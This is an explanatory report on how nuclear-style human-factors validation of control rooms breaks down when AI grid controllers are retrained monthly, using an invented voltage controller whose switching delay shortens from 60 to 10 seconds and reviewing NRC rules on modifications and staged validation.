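# Human-factors validation of AI controllers that are retrained in service

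## What happens when a controller that operators supervise is retrained?

Human-factors validation tests a technical system together with the people who will run it, to find out whether they can do their job with it. The nuclear industry has a well-developed form of this test, called integrated system validation, in which crews of operators work through scenarios on a simulator before a regulator accepts a control room. The crews test a fixed design, but software that learned its behaviour from data can change after the test. Its owner may retrain it every month, changing its learned parameters with new data, and the operators may then be supervising a version that no crew has tested.

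The difficulty particularly concerns AI controllers on electricity grids and pipelines. A controller here is software that acts on a grid, pipeline or plant, or recommends actions to the operators. The crew are the operators on shift who supervise the controller.

### Supervisory control

Automatic equipment does much of the switching on a modern grid, while the crew set the targets, watch the results and step in when something goes wrong. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council, defined supervisory control as the human work of starting, monitoring and adjusting processes in a system that otherwise runs automatically. When the controller fails or meets a situation it cannot handle, the crew assume manual control, a step called the takeover.

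Sheridan's *Automation* divided the supervisor's work into six functions: planning the automatic operation, programming it, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary, and learning from experience. Most of these depend on the operator's mental model, a working understanding of what the controller will do and when it fails. An operator who doesn't know how a controller normally behaves can hardly notice that it is misbehaving. Sheridan listed familiarity and understandability among the ingredients of trust in a machine, and he called the art of inferring people's mental models "still very primitive". If that is right, asking operators whether they understand their controller is a weak check, and it is better to watch them work with it.

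Operators can build a mental model of conventional equipment from a diagram. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint statement of principles by the Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), notes that reactor operators can memorise the logic circuits and readily spot one that is not working as expected, whereas many AI systems give their users little information about how an input leads to an output. A crew that supervises a learned controller must get most of its understanding from working with particular versions of that controller.

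Good automation also makes takeovers rare, so operators get little practice at them and can lose manual skill. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in six other countries warn of this loss in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), voluntary guidance for owners of industrial control systems. They also advise caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

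### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which establishes that a product meets its specification, from validation, which establishes that people can do the job with it. Suppose a specification requires an alarm to sound within one second after the voltage crosses a limit. If the alarm sounds in half a second, it passes verification. But if it sounds along with forty others and no operator picks it out, the control room has failed validation, even though every component did what the specification required.

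Machine-learning engineers use "validation" to mean checking a model against data held back from training. CISA leans towards this usage when it advises owners to "regularly update and validate AI models for accuracy and effectiveness". Under this usage, a utility could truthfully report that it had validated all twelve of a year's releases even if no operator had tried any of them. From here on, validation means testing with operators.

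### How a learned controller changes

The most orderly way to update a controller is to retrain it offline on a schedule. Engineers collect recent data, train a new version away from the live system, check it and release it in place of the old one. The controller's parameters do not change between releases. Monthly schedules are used in practice, at least outside the control room. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025), a study of software that forecasts demand for computing capacity, describes an industrial partner that retrained its models every month. It compares this with retraining only when a statistical detector finds a change in the data. Retraining on detection took less time overall, with little loss of accuracy in most situations and sometimes an improvement. In one case, the detector triggered retraining before enough of the changed data had arrived, which may explain why the resulting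 model did poorly.

Engineers also choose how much past data to train on. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) distinguishes a sliding window, which keeps only the newest data, from full-history retraining, which keeps everything. If engineers retrain a voltage controller each September on the previous three months of data, that data will include no winter storms. The controller could then unintentionally behave differently in the season's first storm from the way the crew remember it behaving the previous winter.

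Fine-tuning on local data starts with an already trained model, perhaps one trained on records from many networks, and continues the training on one utility's own records. It usually takes less data and computing than training from scratch, but the change in behaviour may still be large. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC list models fine-tuned for a different purpose among the things to be careful about, along with third-party AI and possible differences between a model's performance in a test environment and in the field.

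A vendor may also replace the model in its product, even if the utility has trained nothing itself. This can change every learned behaviour at once while the product's name and screens stay the same. CISA describes suppliers building AI into their devices, for example to predict changes in grid frequency. It advises owners to use contracts to obtain explicit details of the AI features and control over when they are on or off.

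With online learning there are no separate releases, because the controller changes its own parameters while in operation. *When to Retrain* (2026) experimentally compares a model that is frozen between full retrains with one that takes a small corrective step after every observation. In the second case, no version stays in place long enough for a crew to get to know it. The reference version, the one last tested with crews, survives only if someone stored a copy, and the running controller starts to differ from it at the first observation after the test.

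### Drift, and the case against freezing

Because the grid changes, an owner who avoids these problems by never retraining the controller risks leaving it out of date. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC describe data drift as occurring when the original data no longer represent the data met in operation, and model drift as occurring when the model no longer faithfully represents what it models. On a grid, rooftop solar panels that greatly reduce the midday load would cause data drift. A new transmission line that alters how far a given switching action moves the voltage would cause model drift, because the controller's learned estimate of that effect would be wrong.

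*When to Retrain* defines concept drift as a change over time in *P*(*y* | *x*), the probability of an outcome *y* given the inputs *x*, and simulates abrupt, gradual and recurring drift. The new line would be an example of abrupt drift, and the seasons an example of recurring drift.

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, ran the broadest test considered here of how much accuracy models lose when they are not retrained. The researchers paired 32 datasets from weather, hospital operations, airlines and finance with four standard kinds of model, giving 128 pairings. In each simulated deployment, they trained a model on one year of data, let some time pass, and divided its squared error on the later data by its squared error at the time of training. A ratio of 1 means no degradation. They saw degradation in 91% of the pairings, even though they had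 deliberately left out datasets with abrupt changes. Some models degraded slowly. One neural network stayed accurate for about a year and then deteriorated sharply, while a simpler model on the same data hardly changed.

The datasets include no grid, and the 91% figure combines mild and severe ageing. But studies of energy forecasting also suggest that models get worse with age. *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting* (2026) tracked forecasts of demand on district heating networks, using models first trained on data from 2020. Retraining whenever a detector found drift cut the average forecast error by 4.4% in 2021 and by 18.4% in 2024, so the benefit of retraining grew as the original models aged. *Towards Continuous Power Forecasting* (2026), which covers 95 power entities, reports that a baseline's error rose to about three and a half times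 its earlier level, from 0.041 in the warm-up phase to 0.142 in the test phase, and interprets this as a sign of considerable concept drift. All of these models make forecasts and do not control equipment. But a voltage controller also relies on learned relations between load, equipment and voltage, and there is little reason to expect those relations to stay accurate for longer.

Retraining has its own hazards. In the district heating study, two of the model types forecast worse after retraining, and the benefit in a given year was not consistently related to how many times the detector had fired. Vela and colleagues likewise concluded that data drift alone can neither explain when models fail nor serve as the signal to retrain them. The risks they name for automatic retraining include "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses what it learned earlier, and dependence on the random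 seed, the arbitrary number used to start training.

One of their side results applies more directly to crews. They trained a model of hospital waiting times on successive three-month windows and examined how each input affected the prediction. The average age of the waiting patients could raise the prediction, lower it or make no difference, depending on when the model was trained, and an accuracy figure would not have shown this. A person who had learned from one version that older patients meant longer waits would have been wrong about another.

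Retraining is also quick, taking about three minutes for the whole suite of models in the heating study. Owners therefore have good reasons to update and few practical obstacles, and CISA tells them to do it regularly. But the nuclear regulators warn that when a system changes its behaviour over time, "previous performance confirmation can quickly become obsolete".

### An invented control room

In this invented example, a transmission control room has six crews, who share the shifts, and an AI voltage controller that the utility's engineers retrain every month. When the voltage sags in part of the network, the controller connects capacitor banks on its own to raise the voltage nearby.

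The reference version waits 60 seconds before switching. Training produced this delay without anyone choosing it, perhaps because many sags in the data cleared up on their own. The crews used this version on the simulator and have worked with it since. They now rely on the minute to look for the cause of the sag, or to block the controller if a maintenance team is near a bank. They have also learned that if a minute passes and nothing switches, the controller has stalled and they should take over.

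Then a month's retraining produces a version that acts after 10 seconds instead of 60 and picks different banks. The average voltage error falls because the controller responds sooner to sags that do not clear by themselves. The specification limits voltage and the number of switching operations per day, but not the delay, because no one had thought of the delay as a requirement. The new version passes verification, the engineers release it, and no display in the control room changes.

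The crew's expectations are now wrong, which can cause several problems. Twenty seconds into a sag, an operator might connect a bank by hand, believing that the controller will stay idle for another 40 seconds. The controller has already connected a different bank, so the voltage overshoots. Another operator might see an unfamiliar bank switch in after 10 seconds, mistake this for a malfunction and take over from a controller that is working properly. Human-factors researchers call such an unexpected action by a machine an automation surprise. In the worst case, the new version stalls and the crew wait the full minute before concluding that it has failed, although 10 seconds of inaction was already a sign of failure. They lose 50 seconds in the very event they are there to handle. Because stalls are rare, they barely affect the average voltage error.

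Crews do learn from experience, which is on Sheridan's list. But six crews who share a 30-day month equally each have about 120 hours with a version before the next one arrives. They can learn only from the sags that occur in those hours, which may not include a stall. A written notice would help more, provided that the engineers know what to put in it. They measured voltage error, so unless somebody also measured the delay, they will report a more accurate controller and omit the delay, the one fact the operators need.

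The harm comes from the crew having a different version in mind from the one that is running. The 10-second version is not in itself harder to supervise, and a crew who knew about it could recognise a stall 50 seconds sooner than before.

Retraining raises three questions that need separate answers. Engineers can use recorded data and simulation to find out whether the new controller is good, and in the example it is, as far as voltage goes. Only crews working with the new version can show whether they can still supervise it, and there is reason for doubt, at least for the first weeks. The third question is whether the old test still counts as evidence. The crews might cope perfectly well with the 10-second version, but a simulator test in which they always had a minute cannot show that they would. Another month's retraining might change nothing that an operator could notice, and then the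 old test would still be good evidence, even though the parameters had changed.

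## What does nuclear human-factors validation test, and what does it hold fixed?

Whether an old crew test still counts as evidence depends on what it examined and what it held fixed. In the United States, Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff review control rooms against the NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model*, which engineers usually call NUREG-0711. It is guidance, not law, but an applicant (a company seeking approval for a plant or a change to one) has good reason to follow it.

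The current version of NUREG-0711 appears to be Revision 3, from 2012. O'Hara, Higgins and Fleger (2012) reported plans for a fourth revision in *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model (NUREG-0711) Revision 3*, but NRC's web page for the document still presented Revision 3 in June 2026. Integrated system validation (ISV) was a known weak spot in the guidance before Revision 3 came out. In a 2010 exercise described by the OECD's nuclear agency (OECD-NEA, 2021), five experts rated 11 topics by their importance and by how soon reviewers needed guidance on them, and ISV ranked first.

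### How the test works

Integrated system validation (ISV) comes late in the design of a control room. By then, engineers have checked the human-system interface (the alarms, displays and controls the crew use) against the requirements of each task and against guidelines on human abilities. ISV then tests whether hardware, software, procedures and people together support safe operation. The testers may belong to the same company as the designers but must never have worked on the design, because testers who expect a design to succeed can give participants unintended cues or rate them generously.

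The applicant sets detailed objectives before the test. These include showing that the smallest permitted crew can cope, that operators finish their tasks in time with an acceptable workload, and that they notice and recover from their own errors.

No test can cover every event, so the applicant draws a sample. It should include normal operation, accidents, failures of instruments and automatic controls, and tasks both with and without detailed procedures. It should also include conditions known to cause people trouble, such as a sudden burst of alarms after a quiet spell. Crews must monitor an automatic system that matters to risk at some point, and NRC lists taking manual control from automatic systems among the activities to sample. NRC also warns applicants against favouring scenarios that are easy to stage, likely to end well or familiar from textbooks.

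One of its hard examples is a ruptured steam generator tube in a plant whose radiation monitors have failed. The main sign of the rupture is missing, and the small changes in pressure and water level could have other causes. The crew have to work out what happened from their understanding of the plant. The applicant writes down each scenario's starting state, the failures and what triggers them, the answers that test staff will give over the telephone, and the condition for stopping, so every crew faces the same situation.

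The crews work on a simulator that must resemble the plant. Its interface has to look and behave like the real one, including controls that no scenario uses, because these may affect how operators use the others. The data on the screens have to come from a model that accurately mirrors the plant. Information and control responses should also reach the crew with the same delays as in the plant, a requirement called data dynamics fidelity. This requirement would be crucial for the invented voltage controller that waits 60 seconds before connecting capacitor banks. A simulated controller that picked the right banks after the wrong delay would fail it, even if every screen were correct.

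The participants should be licensed operators, not instructors or engineers, and should vary in experience, age and qualifications as the plant's operators do. The applicant may not choose known good performers, members of the design organisation or people who took part in earlier evaluations. Participants receive much the same training as plant staff, without rehearsing the chosen scenarios, until their performance changes little from trial to trial. NRC calls this "near asymptotic performance" and expects the applicant to check for it before ISV begins. ISV therefore measures how crews perform after their learning has levelled off.

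Each crew gets a similar range of scenarios, in varied order. The applicant balances the scenarios and their order by hand, because random assignment prevents bias only with a large number of crews. With three or four crews, a random draw could easily give the hardest scenarios to the least experienced people.

Evaluators use pass/fail measures to decide whether the design is acceptable and diagnostic measures to help explain why a crew struggled. Each measure needs a criterion and a reason for choosing it, which may be an engineering requirement, a comparison with one or more existing systems, or expert judgment. The measures cover the state of the plant and the crew's tasks, workload and situation awareness, meaning how closely their understanding of the plant matches its actual condition.

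Validation has to check more than whether the plant stayed within its limits, as O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues explain in *Integrated System Validation* (1997), where they developed the detailed criteria for the NRC. Skilled operators can often compensate for a poor design by working harder, so the plant may behave well while the crew are close to their limit. The crew can also misunderstand the plant's state before any loss of control. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators took a high water level in one vessel to mean that the reactor's cooling system held too much water, when the core was getting too little cooling.

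When performance falls short of a criterion, the applicant records a human engineering discrepancy. The applicant must resolve any discrepancy on a pass/fail measure before the design can be accepted. It must also correct any other discrepancy that has direct safety consequences, but may leave lesser ones uncorrected if it justifies doing so. It also has to consider whether several small problems in one part of the control room add up to a large one. Even before the plant opens, a corrected design generally goes back through the kind of test that exposed the problem, in case the correction has created a new one.

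### What one validation involved

NuScale Power, a US company that designs small reactors, carried out an ISV of a control room from which one crew would run 12 reactors. *Operating Crew Performance with Advanced Technologies* (Tovar and Bowman, 2020), a presentation by two NuScale staff, lists three crews and 12 full-scope scenarios, which makes 36 runs if every crew ran every scenario. The participants first had 56 lectures over nine weeks. Each crew then had 36 simulator sessions over ten weeks, with proficiency exams, a week of ISV-style practice scenarios and a final exam that followed the ISV protocol. NuScale hired the operators in December 2017 and sent its results to the NRC 15 months later, in March 2019.

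NRC's *Human Factors Engineering*, a chapter of its safety evaluation of the NuScale design, describes seven weeks of testing. NRC staff reviewed the test plan beforehand and watched two of the seven weeks. In 2019 they also audited the results, partly to settle open items in their own evaluation, according to the NRC's *Audit Summary Report for the Regulatory Audit of NuScale Power, LLC*. NuScale logged discrepancies for further analysis, but the staff saw none that led operators to make a significant error or had direct safety consequences. The staff accepted the measurements of task performance, situation awareness and workload, and took the results as evidence that the proposed minimum crew of six licensed operators for all 12 reactors was large enough.

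Nuclear Engineering International reports that in an earlier, smaller test in August 2016, two crews each worked through three demanding scenarios to check the staffing plan. In one event, one reactor's power rose unexpectedly, and NRC staff saw the operators identify the change within seconds of it appearing on the displays.

These good results do not carry over very far to a grid, because a transmission crew has more to do. The NuScale design needs no operator action in the accidents it is built to withstand, and the risk analysis found only two operator actions important enough to single out. NuScale is more relevant for its automation, which it relies on more heavily than other US plants do. The NRC staff noted that automation can reduce errors and workload but can also create new kinds of error, either in the automation or in the way operators deal with it. The crews were tested on that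 automation, and the approval rests on the assumption that the finished plant will have it too.

### From a few crews to the real plant

Testing three crews in 12 scenarios cannot prove that every crew will handle every event. O'Hara and colleagues accept this limit. They think nobody can strictly validate a design, and that a design can only survive a serious attempt to show that it is inadequate. They therefore start by assuming that performance is unacceptable and require the test results to show otherwise. A "Type 1" error is accepting a control room in which crews will perform badly, and a "Type 2" error is rejecting a good one. Even if average performance is acceptable, any single run must also be unlikely to fall outside the acceptable range.

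Generalizing from the simulator to the plant depends on four kinds of validity, which O'Hara and colleagues adapted from the standards researchers use to judge experiments.

| Kind of validity | What has to be true | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| System representation | The simulated plant, interface, crews and scenarios adequately represent the real ones | The simulated plant responds faster than the real plant |
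| Performance representation | The measures and pass marks capture what matters for safety | Testers record the state of the plant but ignore workload |
| Test design | The way testers ran the test does not itself explain the results | The least experienced crews get all the hard scenarios |
| Statistical conclusion | The data support a prediction about runs that nobody observed | Crews pass so narrowly that ordinary variation could make the next one fail |

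Even a test that does well on all four has limits. Operators in a simulator know that something is about to go wrong, so they watch more closely than they would on an uneventful night shift. They also lose no production if they intervene too early. Simulator results therefore probably overstate somewhat how quickly a crew will notice a fault in a controller that has worked properly for months. ISV also does not usually capture organisational influences such as safety culture.

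### Which kind of validity retraining breaks first

Retraining a controller breaks system representation validity first, because the tested system no longer represents the one in use. O'Hara and colleagues treat the plant model and the interface as constants, and crews and operating conditions as variables. The constants are active during a scenario, but their characteristics are the same in every run, so the simulator only has to copy them accurately. The variables differ between runs, so the test has to sample them.

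Validation holds the controller fixed because it is part of the simulated plant. Only one version is tested, since there is supposed to be only one. Once the owner starts retraining the controller, the test results cover only one of its versions. An integrated system validation on NuScale's scale would use three crews, 12 scenarios and a single version of the controller. If the controller were retrained monthly, that version would be long out of date by the time the regulator received the results.

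The only post-test changes in the 1997 list of threats to system representation validity are changes in people. For example, if a plant later alters the qualifications it requires, the original participants may no longer be typical of its operators. The list has no equivalent for software that changes after the test, presumably because nobody expected software to change without a formal modification.

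The effect of a small change is harder to establish. O'Hara and colleagues quote an earlier researcher's warning that "even slight changes" in the information operators receive, or in how it is presented, might seriously affect their performance. This warning supports the demand for an accurate simulator, but it does not measure the effect or identify which slight changes do harm.

Updating the controller affects the other kinds of validity less. Suppose crews passed an ISV with the 60-second voltage controller and the utility then released the 10-second version. Test design validity is unaffected, because the old test was still well run, even though the controller it tested is no longer in service. The statistics still support a prediction, but only about crews who have 60 seconds before the controller acts.

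Performance representation validity is less secure, because a pass mark may depend on the old behaviour. Suppose a crew passed if they took over from a stalled controller within 90 seconds of the start of a voltage sag. The reference version should have acted at 60 seconds, so the crew had 30 seconds to respond after it failed to do so. If the new version should act at 10 seconds, the same pass mark would allow the crew 80 seconds of inaction. The owner would need a new pass mark as well as new data.

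Frequent retraining of the controller also undermines the assumption that crews have finished learning. NuScale's participants had about 19 weeks of lectures and simulator sessions, and a monthly retraining schedule would produce four new versions in that time. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because those operators had to learn an entire plant and one controller should take much less time. But if crews need two or three weeks to get used to each version, they will spend much of each month in the stage of learning that ISV deliberately leaves out. Even if the utility ran an ISV on every version with fully practised crews, the results would overstate what the crews on shift could do.

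### What happens before and after the crew test

Nuclear plants rely on more than a single human-factors test. Designers try out parts of the interface with operators long before integrated system validation (ISV). Idaho National Laboratory, which studies the modernisation of US control rooms, describes how to apply verification and validation throughout the design process. NRC staff can also make favourable findings before the design is finished. For a later NuScale plant, the US460, they found the control-room design process acceptable although the human-factors design was incomplete.

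After the ISV, the applicant checks that the plant as built matches the validated design by comparing the actual interface, procedures and training materials with the design documents. The applicant then corrects or justifies any differences. For the NuScale design that went through the ISV, the NRC requires an inspection of the finished plant before start-up. This check protects system representation validity by catching differences that would make the simulator a poor representation of the plant.

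This check works poorly for a learned controller. An inspector who compared screens and documents would find no difference between the 60-second and 10-second versions. Comparing the software files would reveal the change, but it would also flag every other retraining, including those no operator could notice. Neither comparison would show whether the crew test still applies. The inspection also takes place before start-up, whereas retraining begins afterwards.

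Once the plant is running, the guide relies mainly on human performance monitoring, which starts when the plant first loads fuel and continues throughout the plant's life. The monitoring should give adequate assurance that the ISV's conclusions "remain valid with time". NRC staff do not intend plants to repeat the full validation periodically, but they do expect a new ISV for modifications that may change the crew's tasks.

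The programme tracks trends in operator performance, including after modifications, and focuses mainly on the actions that matter most for safety. When performance gets worse, the plant has to find the cause, correct it and check for similar problems elsewhere. The plant can do much of this through its existing arrangements for training operators and correcting faults. NuScale, as the designer, left the programme to whichever company eventually runs a plant.

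This arrangement makes sense where equipment stays the same unless someone formally modifies it. The plant has to keep monitoring operators because they forget skills and retire, while the modification process covers changes to the equipment. Retraining an AI controller changes the equipment on a schedule. Unless the owner treats each release as a modification, monitoring is the only part of the guide that could detect the effects on the crew.

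### What monitoring can detect

Monitoring works best for problems that recur often. If the voltage controller handles five sags a day, operators have 150 chances in a 30-day month to override it needlessly. A rise in overrides after a release would probably be visible within a week or two. Monitoring could also detect operators taking longer on routine tasks, or a habit from the old version that interferes with using the new one.

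Stalls are much harder to learn about. Suppose the controller stalls once a year on average, at random times. The chance that a version doesn't stall during its month in service is *e*^(−1/12), or about 92%, so most versions would be replaced before anyone saw how a crew handles their failure. Any one of the six crews would have only about a 1.4% chance of facing a stall in a given month. A clean record would provide almost no evidence about takeovers, which are the events for which the crew's expectations matter most.

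Keeping records for longer would be of limited help. After five years the utility might have data on five stalls, but probably from five different versions of the controller. Pooling them assumes that the versions are alike from the crew's point of view, which is what is in doubt. A nuclear plant can more reasonably combine years of records, because its design is supposed to stay the same between known modifications.

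The NRC guide says that if a plant cannot measure or simulate performance in an accident, it should use the closest information available. It also suggests using periodic simulator training to detect declining crew skills before they affect safety. Instructors can stage a stall in the simulator instead of waiting for a real one. The operators will still expect trouble, as they do in an ISV, but every crew will practise the takeover.

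For a retrained controller, however, these exercises are informative only if the simulator runs the current version. If it still runs the 60-second version, crews who wait a minute before they take over will do well in every exercise but will be 50 seconds late in the control room. The utility's monitoring records would show no decline since the ISV, because the simulator and the crews' expectations would be out of date in the same way.

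## Which changes make a nuclear plant validate again?

Monitoring would probably miss a change in how a controller stalls, so somebody has to recognise in advance that a modification needs a new crew test. NUREG-0711, the review guide NRC staff use, describes the modifications for which they expect one. A separate regulation, 10 CFR 50.59, determines whether the plant needs the NRC's permission to make the change.

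### The conditions for a new crew test

NRC staff expect to review an integrated system validation (ISV) for any modification that may:

- change the tasks of the plant's personnel;
- change the demands of a task, for example its dynamics, complexity or workload; or
- affect the human-system interface or procedures in ways that may degrade performance.

This threshold is low because the modification only has to be capable of such an effect. The test still applies if the control room interface stays the same, and the scenarios have to cover whatever aspects of performance the modified design affects. When only the plant's systems change, the applicant also has to identify any new monitoring and control demands and check that the existing displays and controls can meet them.

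A minor change may not need an ISV if the applicant can reasonably expect it to have little or no overall effect on workload and the likelihood of error. An engineer who moves a gauge a few centimetres along a panel can easily argue this, because they know exactly what changed.

The ISV for a modification can be smaller than the one for a new plant, since it only has to sample tasks that involve the modification. But it also has to examine what operators carry over from the old equipment. NRC staff are concerned about negative transfer of learning, in which habits that suited the old equipment cause mistakes on the new.

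Under the guide, an applicant replacing an older system with a digital one also has to consider how people actually used the old system. If the replacement doesn't support one of those uses, the applicant records a human engineering discrepancy, even if the designers never planned that use. Design documents won't show unplanned uses, so somebody has to ask the operators or watch them work.

### The voltage controller under these conditions

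If the hypothetical voltage controller were in a nuclear control room, the change from 60 seconds to 10 would call for a new ISV. The crew's tasks would nominally stay the same, but the crew would have 50 seconds less to investigate a sag or block the controller. The guide's wording on task dynamics covers this change. The exemption should not apply, because an operator who relies on the old timing could easily make an error.

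The guidance on unplanned uses fits the example even better, because the crews' reliance on the 60-second delay is such a use. An engineer who asked the crews how they worked with the reference version would probably learn about it. The ISV could then test operators who had months of experience with the 60-second version in a sag where the 10-second version stalls.

All of this depends on somebody knowing that the delay has changed. In an ordinary modification, an engineer who replaces a 60-second timer with a 10-second one writes down the new value, and reviewers work from that description. After a retraining, the description may only record that the engineers used newer data and that the average voltage error fell. A conscientious reviewer could find nothing there that concerns the crew and apply the exemption for minor changes.

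Another reviewer might call for an ISV after every retraining, because any retraining may change task dynamics and nobody has shown otherwise. NuScale's ISV took seven weeks of testing, so 12 a year would take 84 weeks. A test limited to voltage control would be much shorter, but the utility would also have to plan it, recruit crews and analyse the results, all within a month. The conditions give a sensible answer once engineers know how two versions differ in behaviour, but they include no method for finding that out.

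### Programmes of many small changes

NUREG-0711 allows for plants that modernise piece by piece. NRC staff see minimal disruption to operations as the advantage of making many small modifications, but they list several drawbacks. Equipment may unexpectedly affect the plant, for example by starting when it should not. As new systems accumulate in the control room, their interfaces may become inconsistent, and people may be unsure how each one works. Training on small modifications may also be lacking, so plant staff use the new systems poorly or not at all. This last problem seems especially likely with a retrained controller, because a monthly release can look too small to justify a training session, particularly when its description contains nothing to teach.

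The guide's main remedy is to put each modification through a human factors programme that keeps old and new equipment consistent. The applicant should also verify that each modification meets a clear operational need. Monthly retraining is hard to reconcile with this, because it produces a new version whether or not anyone needs one. Retraining only when a detector finds drift would fit better, although the detector would measure drift in the data rather than what the control room needs.

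Before starting up with any modification in place, the plant has to update its procedures and crew training and ensure that staff are fully trained and qualified on the change. It then monitors start-up and early operation to check that staff know the new equipment well enough, that habits from the old equipment aren't causing errors and that teamwork hasn't suffered. With monthly releases, the plant may still be monitoring one version when the next arrives.

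The closest parallel to a frequently retrained controller is what NRC staff call an interim configuration. When a plant spreads a large modification over several outages (shutdowns for refuelling and maintenance), it runs with a mixture of old and new equipment between them. The staff regard these stages as especially prone to error unless the plant fully addresses them in its analysis, training and procedures. The applicant has to do a task analysis for each interim configuration, write temporary procedures and train people to use them. It also has to update the human reliability analysis, which estimates how likely people are to fail at tasks that affect risk. It runs an ISV on an interim configuration only if the affected tasks have a large enough effect on risk.

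Interim configurations may last for a whole refuelling cycle, which is commonly 18 months at US plants. A controller retrained monthly would go through 18 versions in that time, each needing its own task analysis, and would never reach a final design. The arrangement therefore doesn't transfer directly, but tying crew tests to risk is still useful. A utility could reserve simulator time for versions that change takeovers or other actions with serious consequences. It would have to watch for small changes adding up, since several successive versions might each qualify for the exemption.

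### Whether the plant needs permission

US law requires a licence amendment for significant changes to a nuclear plant, and the NRC's commissioners have considerable discretion over what counts as significant. Their rule, 10 CFR 50.59, allows the company that runs a plant to make certain changes to the facility or its procedures without prior NRC approval. The plant's engineers first screen a proposed change to see whether it could adversely affect a function the safety analysis relies on. If it could, they evaluate it against eight criteria, which include a more than minimal increase in the frequency of an accident or in the likelihood that important equipment will malfunction, the possibility of a new type of accident, and a departure from the analysis methods in the plant's safety report. If the change meets any of the eight, the company must apply for an amendment.

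None of the criteria mentions operators directly. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the US industry's trade association, covers operators in NEI 96-07, the guidance that plants generally use for this process. Its Appendix D, on digital equipment, divides operators' work into detecting a change, assessing the situation, planning a response and carrying it out. Engineers consider whether a new interface makes any of these harder. If it increases the time an operator needs to respond, that could count as an adverse effect.

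The retrained voltage controller could pass through this process without being validated again. Its function is to control voltage, and it now does so more accurately, so engineers might well screen it out as an improvement. They might not ask the questions about operators, because those concern interface changes and no display has changed.

An error at this stage would also keep NRC staff from applying the conditions for a new ISV. The staff use NUREG-0711 to review applications, including those for licence amendments. The engineers make the initial decision from the company's own description of what changed. If they conclude that they don't need an amendment, the staff receive no application and have no occasion to ask for an ISV before the change goes ahead. The company can still test its crews voluntarily, and inspectors may examine its reasoning later.

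*Guidance for the Review of Changes to Human Actions* (NUREG-1764), another NRC guide, covers changes to what operators must do. It might apply, for example, if a plant wanted to rely on an operator to start a pump that used to start automatically. Reviewers grade the human action by risk and give actions in the highest category the most demanding human-factors review. Because the grade depends on what could happen if people fail, a small technical change can receive a thorough review.

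By this standard, taking over from a stalled voltage controller would probably deserve more attention than reading its monthly performance report. A grid utility could apply the principle without a reactor's elaborate risk model, using rough estimates of how often crews have to take over and what happens if they do so 50 seconds late.

### The changes proposed in 2026

The rules on permission may soon loosen. On 1 July 2026 the NRC announced a proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, which would amend 10 CFR 50.59 in two ways. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026), the official text appeared on 16 July and comments closed on 31 August. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* quotes the NRC's chairman as expecting the commission to review a final version around the end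 of 2026 or early in 2027. Until a final rule takes effect, plants must use the existing criteria.

One amendment would let a company use a probabilistic risk assessment to show that a change causes no more than a minimal increase in accident frequency or equipment malfunctions. This kind of model combines the chances of equipment failures and human errors to estimate how often serious accidents would happen. For existing reactors, its main results are the frequencies of core damage and of a large early release of radioactive material. The company could use only a model that fully covers the proposed change and that the NRC has accepted in an earlier application. The change would also have to preserve safety margins and defence in depth, which means several independent layers of protection. Using this method would be voluntary, and the amendment would not change the other six criteria.

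A company probably could not use this route for a learned controller. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC stated in 2024 that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. Without that probability, or at least a defensible upper limit on it, the model is unlikely to cover the change fully.

The risk calculation also depends on assumptions about how reliably operators perform important actions. According to the NRC guide, one purpose of an ISV is to validate those assumptions. Suppose a risk model uses a 2% rate for crews failing to take over from a stalled controller, based on tests with the 60-second version. If engineers use the same rate for the 10-second version, they assume that the change has no effect on the crew. The calculation would then appear to show that a crew test was unnecessary, although the engineers had already assumed the result of that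 test.

The other amendment concerns methods of safety analysis, such as the computer models that predict how a reactor will behave in an accident. At present, a company generally needs NRC approval to depart from a method in its safety report, unless the results are conservative or essentially the same, or the NRC has already approved the new method for that use. Under the NRC proposal, a company could get approval for a programme of verification, validation and uncertainty quantification, and then change the methods it covers without asking each time. The NRC would review how the company decides that a model is credible, and would no longer have to review every model.

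The owner of a retrained controller might want something similar. The NRC expects the proposal to help especially developers of new reactor designs, who could use operating data to improve their methods without repeated full reviews. The NRC would require a process suited to each method rather than a single generic one.

But the amendment covers models that engineers use for analysis, and operators do not supervise those models during a shift. The NRC considers a model credible if its predictions are accurate and appropriate for their intended use. The 10-second voltage controller might do very well by that standard. For the approach to suit controllers, an approved programme would have to measure behaviour that matters to the crew, such as delays before switching, and set rules for when crews must test a new version.

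### Validating in stages

Nuclear engineers have some experience of combining crew tests from different stages of a project. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency has promoted multi-stage validation, in which a project runs a coordinated series of tests as the design matures and bases its conclusion on all of them. The early tests can expose problems while they are still cheap to correct, and they provide more observations than a single final test with three or four crews. But they may use an unfinished design, a simpler simulator or different operators, so the applicant has to explain why the early results still apply to the finished control room.

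As the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland modernised its control systems in steps, researchers from VTT, the Finnish technical research centre, evaluated new control-room designs with its operators. They developed the "systems usability case" to bring the results together. Like a safety case, it is a structured argument that links each claim about a system to the evidence for it. A later test can then strengthen or weaken particular claims without the team having to start again.

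Such a structure could help with a retrained controller, because an update may undermine only some of the claims. The table applies the idea to the invented voltage controller.

| Claim | Evidence from tests of the 60-second version | Effect of the 10-second release |
|---|---|---|
| Operators can tell which capacitor banks are connected | Crews read the display correctly | The evidence still applies if the display and its data are the same |
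| Operators can block switching near a maintenance team | Crews did so within 60 seconds | The owner needs a new test, because crews now have 10 seconds |
| Operators take over promptly from a stalled controller | Crews took over within 90 seconds of the start of a sag | The owner needs a new time limit and a new test |

With the claims set out this way, the owner could run a short test of blocking and takeovers and keep the evidence about the display. But someone would still have to measure the delay before filling in the last column.

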